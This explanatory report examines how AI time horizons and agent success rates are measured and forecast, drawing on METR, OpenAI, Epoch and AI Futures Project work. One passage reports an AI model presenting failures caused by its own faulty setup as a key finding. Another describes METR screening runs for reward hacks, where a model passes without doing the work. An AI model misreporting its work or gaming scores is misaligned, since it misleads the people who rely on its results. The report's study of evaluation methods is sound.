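Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and they get better at choosing. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers assigned to agents could explain part of the rise. The effect could be large because success depends heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If a team that had delegated only the coding tasks switched 39 percent of its requests to monitoring, its overall success rate would rise from 25 to 46 percent without any improvement in the model.

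Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If people give a better model harder work, its success rate may barely change. The rise from 23 to 46 percent could therefore overstate or understate the improvement. An evaluator could separate model improvement from changes in delegation by saving a random sample of March's requests, with the files the agents had at the time, and running October's agents on them.

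The rates look much lower because they exclude tasks in which someone intervened. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that share applied to March, when agents completed 13 percent of such tasks unaided, the rate including assisted successes would have been above 26 percent. METR's agents get no help either, but they start with complete written instructions. A researcher who types a short request and later adds a missing detail has intervened, though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

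Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the published success rates too high or too low. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain, and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The published rate would be 46 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 62 percent. The uncertain tasks probably include a lot of open-ended work, because its success is hard to judge. If so, this method favours tasks with checkable results, as METR's suite does, though probably to a lesser degree.

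The human times are estimates too. If they are no more accurate than METR's, many tasks in the two-to-four-hour band could belong in a different one. Estimates made after reading the agent's session could also be biased, because a task may seem to need more human time if the agent struggled with it for a long time.

OpenAI's other usage figures are even weaker evidence of task length. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That total combines the running time of many agents working at once, and none of it needs to be on a long task. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This shows how much researchers value the agents, but a team could value them that highly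 for doing thousands of half-hour jobs.

### Naam's comparison with converted horizons

Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's data contradict METR-style forecasts. Naam compared 80 percent horizons converted from scores on Epoch AI's capability index with the 80 percent horizons in the companies' own work. For matched models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models as of 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

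Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from OpenAI's success rates, so Naam's figure for OpenAI is a fair reading of the data. Naam took Google's figure from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The two companies' figures are close, but Naam describes Google as starting to follow OpenAI's example. If they used similar methods, they may share errors.

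If Naam used the same 12 minutes for the matched comparison, a ratio of 33 gives a converted 80 percent horizon of about six and a half hours. OpenAI's agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so the converted horizon overstates how often researchers can delegate such a task and get a finished result.

The choice of success rate accounts for part of the 33-fold ratio, so METR's horizons are not necessarily 33 times too long. Converting GPT-6 Astra's index score gives a 50 percent horizon of 21 to 57 hours, depending on the assumptions. This is 9 to 26 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October rates. The comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers were using models about as strong as Astra.

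Some of the requests may also have been impossible. Naam lists this among the objections answered in an addendum. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, but requests in real work aren't screened this way. The table shows how the October horizons change if we assume some share of the requests in both bands was impossible and exclude them.

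| Share of requests that were impossible | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 h 1 min | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 77 minutes |

Mistakes by the classifier have a similar effect. If it misjudges one task in ten, a true success rate of 95 percent on short tasks is measured as 86 percent. The measured rate can then fall below 80 percent at a task length where the true rate is still above 80 percent.

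The two sets of human times may also describe different people. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, rather than a newcomer like METR's contractors, the same task would count as shorter at OpenAI than at METR. Newcomers needed roughly 80 extra minutes on METR's own code. If we add 80 minutes to OpenAI's 80 percent horizon and assume that a fifth of the requests were impossible, the horizon becomes about two hours and the ratio falls from 33 to about 3.

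Nobody has measured either of those adjustments for OpenAI's tasks, so a ratio of 3 is no more certain than 33. The calculation shows that two fairly ordinary differences could account for most of the gap. The rest could come from how index scores were converted into hours, or from real work being harder for AI than tests of the same length. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported a gap, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

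OpenAI's success rates indicate how much work an organisation like it can hand over today much better than a converted horizon does. They are less useful for finding out what a model could do with complete instructions and a feasible task. To measure how much of the gap comes from the work itself, a company could pick a hundred delegated tasks at random, have staff write full instructions for them, and time people who are new to the project on the same tasks.

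### Judging the whole piece of work

A scoring program checks only the requirements its author thought to include. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one. A program that checks three of them would pass the agent's work about 27 percent of the time, while a reviewer who insists on all ten would accept it about 1 percent of the time.

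In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements in the grading rubric on average. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

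In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra let the models it was testing produce too few tokens (units of text), and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A script that checked for a completed experiment and a written report could have passed this work, even though its main conclusion came from a faulty setup.

No model produced acceptable work, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once models can do it, the success rate on the remaining tasks stays near zero however much the models improve. Even so, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

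METR found a similar weakness when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026).

METR has since added more tasks that need judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account of the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are consistent if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

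In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its tests of Opus 5.5. Rating an argument probably takes a person minutes. A model can therefore have a horizon of many hours on software and still do worse than people on a short task that depends on judgement.

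These results are difficult to turn into a correction for a time horizon, because "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. But the results still give forecasters a reason not to assume that a model with a 20-hour horizon can choose a research question or design a good experiment just because a person could do so in less than 20 hours.

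The rate of progress may also differ between the two kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because programs can check the answers. Programs also score METR's tasks, so its doubling time could be too short for work that only people can judge.

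### Relying on evidence from inside a company

In June, METR could not find an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

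By September, METR had come to rely mainly on information from Anthropic to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

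On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this assessment drew on "much more internal information" than its evaluation of that model. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall conclusion as roughly a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a wider range of about 1.3 to 3.

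If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to the same number of points on an index, progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate would shorten TH1.1's doubling time from 131 days to 69. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives doubling times of 87 to 47 days. The assessment could change a forecast a lot, but it doesn't show whether any model's current horizon is ten hours or a hundred.

The speed-up depends partly on how an analyst draws the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This version also fitted the data quite well. A bigger model could cause such a jump even if AI had not sped up the research, and a forecaster who mistook the jump for faster growth would predict too much progress afterwards. METR had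 argued that a jump alone was not the explanation, and dprkay's version still includes some acceleration.

Another objection, from Grendel1209 (2026) in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, is that if AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a similar speed-up should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. In OpenAI's data, researchers used far more agent output and changed many more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is some evidence against a large speed-up. However, computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and choosing experiments better could speed up research without increasing their number.

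Anthropic has also published a measure of delegation. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The 26 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent because it includes supervised work, which OpenAI may not count as unaided success. It also can't be converted into a horizon, because Claude could reach 26 percent by leading many short tasks or a few long ones.

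METR had access to evidence that could help settle some of these questions, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. Outsiders can redraw the published trend, as dprkay did, but they can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance rather than from larger models or more computing power. A forecaster who adopts the figure of 1.9 therefore relies partly on METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

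## Forecasting beyond the longest measured task

To forecast when models will reach a given time horizon, a forecaster needs the present horizon, its doubling time, and an assumption about whether the doubling time will stay constant. If it does, the wait until the best horizon rises from h to a target H is

days = D × log₂(H / h)

Here D is the doubling time in days and log₂(H / h) is the number of doublings remaining. Evaluators know D better than h, and they know least about whether D will change.

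### Published doubling times

METR's doubling times depend on the suite and on which models the trend includes.

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
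| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | | 17 times |
| TH2 | up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months | | 10 times |

The TH1 and TH1.1 figures come from METR's January 2026 announcement of TH1.1. The TH2 figure comes from Faisal's (2026) news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information's reporting on METR's November update.

METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1. When it combined those models' old results with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days. Growth since 2023 is faster on TH1.1 because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose. From the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated time horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1.

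The choice of period matters even more than the choice of suite. Trends that start later are faster, but they rest on fewer models, so new releases can change them quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on TH1 at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for the two years together was 109 days, shorter than either of those estimates.

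### Why the rate is more reliable than the level

If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time hardly changes, as ErnestScribbler found. An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time more, especially over short periods. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 131 days, and METR has timed the short tasks correctly but overestimated by a factor of two how long the longest ones take humans. As models move from short tasks to long ones, their measured horizons gain an extra doubling that has nothing to do with ability. The doubling time then looks like 111 days if the move takes two years, but 76 days if it takes six months, which would make a forecaster think progress had sped up sharply.

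Noise in the human times has a similar effect near the top of a suite's range of task lengths. Barry's correction for this noise, done for METR, lowers the end of the trend by about two thirds of a doubling.

Errors of this kind probably can't explain all of the acceleration. A steady 196-day doubling time would look like 89 days over two years only if METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of about 22 relative to the short ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the TH1.1 results, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human times, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. But a threefold error would be enough to make 109 days look like 89, so the difference between those two rates deserves little weight.

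### A projection to a month of work

In early 2026, Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, at about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take another 3.8 doublings, or 498 days at 131 days per doubling. The dates in the table count from early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
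|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 4.98 | 443 days (April 2027) | 652 days (November 2027) | 976 days (October 2028) |
| 12 hours | 3.80 | 338 days (January 2027) | 498 days (June 2027) | 745 days (February 2028) |
| 66 hours | 1.34 | 119 days (June 2026) | 175 days (July 2026) | 262 days (October 2026) |

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, whatever the target. An error in the doubling time moves the date further for longer targets. Increasing the doubling time from 131 days to 196 delays the 167-hour date by about eight months and the date for 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by about 16 months.

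Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that extending the long-run trend in a straight line gave 167 hours in 2030. With the same 196-day doubling time, the forecast now reaches 167 hours in February 2028, because rapid growth since 2024 has put the starting point well above the old trend line.

METR's November update allows a loose check. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 131 days gives 36 hours at the start of September and 55 on 20 November, so a 40-hour week fits well. But TH2 contains different tasks from TH1.1, and the times for its long tasks are estimates. The 5.3-hour starting point with an 89-day doubling time would also have given 50 hours by 20 November, so a forecaster can't use this result to tell which row or column was right.

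### Arguments for exponential growth and for faster growth

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates. The exponential trend, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, is therefore something METR observed and not a result of how it calculates horizons. The simplest forecast is that the trend continues.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that even the recent pace won't last. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which AI companies could expand very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it makes up a sizeable share, they can't multiply it by ten again without a huge increase in total spending. The essay predicted a return to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November suggests this hadn't happened yet, though a trend fitted to several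 years of models would be slow to show it.

Epoch AI provides some support for this explanation. It found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and no comparable acceleration on a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

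The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do everything people can do would complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa considers this a good argument.

Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split between several people, but that a month-long software project is much easier to split, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

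Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would change the apparent shape of growth. If a team of ten can do a 2,000-hour project in six weeks, a model that goes from 200-hour tasks to 2,000-hour projects has improved tenfold in labor hours but perhaps very little in calendar time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for studying explosive growth, because they can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. It starts from a simple equation for the growth of some ability A:

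dA/dt = k Aʳ

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. With r at 1.15, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the last. Under other equations, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. According to the paper, unless growth is assumed to follow the simple equation, results from a limited period can't show whether A will become infinite at a finite date.

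The other argument for faster growth is that AI now speeds up AI research, and the acceleration compounds if the resulting models speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the compounding continuing, which no horizon measurement can establish.

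### Four curves through the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests the shape of the trend by fitting four curves to the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, with ability on a logarithmic scale of task length. On this scale, a straight line means exponential growth, a quadratic curve means accelerating growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different dates.

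| Shape | 50 percent horizon of one month (95 percent interval) | 50 percent horizon of 125 years (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
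| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The post also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law bent upwards, so there was little sign of growth slower than exponential.

Kwa replied that results from models going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. The author then added those older models, and the curves still fitted about equally well. None of them fitted a visible kink in the trend well, so any smooth curve may be the wrong description. The author also acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats every human completion time as exact.

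The post's linear doubling time is 4.3 months, almost the same as METR's 131 days, yet its one-month date is over a year later than the June 2027 projection above. Part of the gap arises because the post doesn't include Opus 4.6. The rest probably comes from how the post defines a month, since its dates fit 720 hours much better than 167. Those definitions differ by 2.1 doublings, or about nine months at this rate.

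### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, originally built its AI Futures Model on METR's time horizons. The model predicts when a leading AI company will have an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose the time horizon such an AI would need, then estimated when companies would have enough effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to reach it.

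The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A simpler calculation in calendar time, starting from a 12-hour horizon with a first doubling that takes 131 days, shows why.

| Time for each later doubling | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
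|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent less than the last | 374 days | 529 days | 655 days |
| 10 percent less than the last | 432 days | 708 days | 1,310 days |
| The same | 498 days | 967 days | never |
| 10 percent more than the last | 572 days | 1,337 days | never |

The four assumptions give dates that differ by about six months for a month of work and by more than two years for a year of work. Past results can hardly distinguish between them, because after four doublings, constant growth and growth that speeds up by 10 percent are only 74 days apart, while a factor-of-two error in a single horizon shifts that point by 131 days.

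In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The median doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement, which he based on his judgement of one model rather than a measurement, alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

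By August the group preferred other evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The group's favourite replacement was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate the part of uplift above 1, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, and another doubling brings uplift to 3.

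METR's November assessment of Anthropic then changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

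| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

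These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. None of the methods in the table uses a time horizon, so they don't require timing people on long tasks. But they depend heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

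The evidence is also hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are now updating too quickly. METR assessed the automation of AI research, not whether an AI that excels at it would soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that companies are slow to collect. Tadepalli also argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, progress would slow when that computing power stops increasing so fast.

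### Scoring a forecast from January 2026

On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. She started from a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster. In March, after METR measured Opus 4.6, she guessed that the true figure for December would be over 100 hours. The table shows the doubling times her numbers imply, counted from each model's release.

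| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Starting horizon | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 5 hours | 15 hours | 254 days |
| January, median | 5 hours | 24 hours | 178 days |
| January, 80th percentile | 5 hours | 40 hours | 134 days |
| March | 12 hours | over 100 hours | under 108 days |

Two weeks after the January forecast, METR published its 131-day doubling time, which matches Cotra's 80th percentile almost exactly. If she had used that rate for her median, she would have forecast about 40 hours, which is also the work week Faisal reports for recent models. If Faisal's figure is right, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, but the result was at the edge of her range. With a few weeks of the year left, her March guess looks too high by a factor of about 2.5.

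Neither score is final, because Cotra was forecasting horizons on the software tasks in METR's suite at the time, and METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours on that suite. She also qualified her March guess with "if we could measure this", and nobody could have scored that guess if METR had not released TH2.

Among other forecasts, those based on the long-run trend have tended to be too slow, while some based on a sudden acceleration were too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes.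 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that estimate to about 75 percent.

### Writing a question that someone can resolve

In late 2025 a METR researcher asked colleagues how long the longest 50 percent horizon would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68 percent that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average chance of 29 percent that it would exceed 32 hours. Their answers imply a median of about 22 hours, three doublings above the record at the time.

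The poll's forecasts applied only if METR reported something analogous to its existing measure, and could not be scored otherwise. Respondents put the chance of such a report at only about 60 percent, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

A condition like this also changes what the forecast means, because METR is most likely to stop reporting when models are very strong. Suppose someone thinks the true horizon has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 32 hours, and expects METR to report a figure with 40 percent probability if it does and 80 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a report is then 60 percent, as in the poll. Given a report, the chance of a horizon above 32 hours is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 percent, so this person would answer 33 percent even though their unconditional forecast is 50 percent. Anyone who reads the poll's 29 percent as a forecast of AI ability may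 therefore think METR's staff were more sceptical than they were.

METR's staff could now resolve the poll in two ways. If TH2 counts as analogous, a work week exceeds both thresholds. If only the old suite counts, METR has no precise figure above 16 hours, so they couldn't resolve the 32-hour question. The poll should have named the suite and given a rule for replacing it. One workable rule is to rescale the threshold by the median change among recent models that METR has measured on both suites. For the five models from 2025 that METR re-estimated, moving from TH1 to TH1.1 raised horizons by 7 to 55 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Under this rule, a 20-hour threshold on TH1 would have become 23.6 hours on TH1.1.

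The question also needs a fallback in case METR publishes nothing, ideally one that doesn't depend on human times. For a 40-hour threshold, the fallback could be a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at least 17 points above GPT-5's, based on five points per doubling of the time horizon. Comparing the two scores on the same day keeps later changes to the whole index from affecting the result. The conversion is rough, but forecasters would know it before they answered.

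If METR publishes only a lower bound, how a question resolves depends on its threshold. If METR reports that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, a question with a 10-hour threshold resolves "yes", but one with a 32-hour threshold remains open and should go to the fallback. Resolving the 32-hour question as "no" would penalize forecasters for correctly expecting a model too capable for the suite to measure.

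METR's results lag behind model releases, so a question about models released by 31 December should allow METR until the end of February to publish. Question writers should also specify whether a later correction counts. For example, a question about whether Opus 4.6's time horizon exceeded 13 hours would have resolved "yes" in February 2026 and "no" after METR fixed its fitting procedure in March.

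A forecaster who mainly cares about the speed of progress can ask about a ratio instead. For example, will the best model released in 2027 have at least seven times the horizon of the best model released in 2026, measured on the same suite? A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year. An error that changes all the human times by the same factor cancels out of the ratio, but METR would still need tasks long enough to measure the newer model.

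## Labelling claims that go beyond the measurements

A chart can show GPT-5's measured horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes and a projected horizon of 167 hours in June 2027 as identical dots. METR measured the first by running GPT-5 on more than two hundred tasks, whereas the projection comes from multiplying the number of doublings by the days each one takes. A short label beside each figure would let readers tell them apart. The six labels below are a proposal, not an established standard.

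### Six labels and when to use them

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Measured on timed tasks | The suite has at least ten tasks longer than the figure, and most tasks between half and twice its length have successful human timings |
| Measured on estimated tasks | The suite has at least ten longer tasks, but most human times near the figure are somebody's judgement |
| Lower bound only | The suite has fewer than ten longer tasks, or the confidence interval extends past the longest task |
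| Converted from another index | Someone calculated the figure from the model's score on a different scale |
| Extrapolated from a trend | The figure describes a future date or a model that nobody has tested |
| Expert judgement | An outsider could not recalculate the figure from the published inputs |

If several descriptions fit, the figure gets the lowest matching label in the table. For example, a trend drawn through converted index scores is an extrapolation. The cut-off of ten tasks is arbitrary, although with fewer than ten, one extra pass raises the success rate on them by more than 10 percentage points. Evaluators should set the cut-off before they see a model's results.

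GPT-5's horizon probably counts as measured on timed tasks. Its interval ends at eight hours, and TH1.1 has 31 tasks at least that long. About 70 percent of the tasks under eight hours have human timings, excluding tasks that take a few seconds.

A short condition is enough to label an extrapolation. The newsletter Understanding AI forecast that models would do week-long tasks the following year "if this pace of progress continues". Expert judgements need a name, a date and a range. Cotra gave 20th and 80th percentiles with her January forecast for the end of 2026, but her March guess of over 100 hours had no upper bound, so it is harder to score or to combine with other people's forecasts.

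### What to report with a figure

Seven facts let a reader check the label. The table gives them for METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Item | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 50 percent |
| Interval | 5.3 to 66 hours (95 percent) |
| Suite version | TH1.1, with the curve-fitting correction of 3 March 2026 |
| Longest task | no more than 30 hours |
| Tasks near the figure that people were timed on | 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more |
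| Domain | software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Scoring method | a program, with human review of suspicious runs |

The suite version should include the testing software. METR measured GPT-4o's horizon on the same TH1 tasks as 9.2 minutes in its old software and 6.0 minutes in its new software. Of the five models compared this way, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in their task scores.

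The scoring method should cover what happens after the program scores a run. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. A model that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more, so its failure is weaker evidence of inability than a wrong answer is.

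Published checklists already cover much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and a statement of whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. For human baselines, it also asks how the humans' test differed from the AI's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting framework, asks evaluators to define a correct answer, explain why the scoring is valid, and report how they checked any AI judge.

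A time horizon also needs to be reported with the share of timed tasks that are close to it in length. A developer could describe its human baseline in full and still mislead readers by making a claim about week-long work when all the timed tasks took under an hour. Nguyen and Fithian also want their diagnostic plots shown beside every horizon.

### Choosing the number after "at least"

Chemists have long had to report concentrations that their instruments can't measure exactly. They calibrate an instrument with samples of known concentration and trust it only within the range those samples cover. If the instrument can't detect a pollutant, the laboratory reports "less than" followed by the detection limit, because the instrument can't show that the concentration is zero. American environmental laboratories also attach letters to their results, such as U for "not detected", J for an approximate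 value and E for a reading above the calibrated range.

When a model's 50 percent horizon is too long to measure, an evaluator can use a higher success rate, such as 80 percent, which gives a shorter horizon. This is the nearest equivalent to a chemist diluting a sample tenfold when a reading is too high, then multiplying the new reading by ten. But the evaluator has no fixed number to multiply by, because the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has ranged from about four to ten.

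The number in an "at least" claim should come from the lower end of the estimate's interval, not from the point where the task suite stops being reliable. Suppose the suite is reliable up to 16 hours and a model's estimated horizon is 20 hours, with an interval from 8 to 60. This result supports "at least 8 hours", not "at least 16 hours". A chemical reading far above the strongest calibration sample does show that the concentration is high, because the instrument's error is usually small, but the error in this horizon estimate is large.

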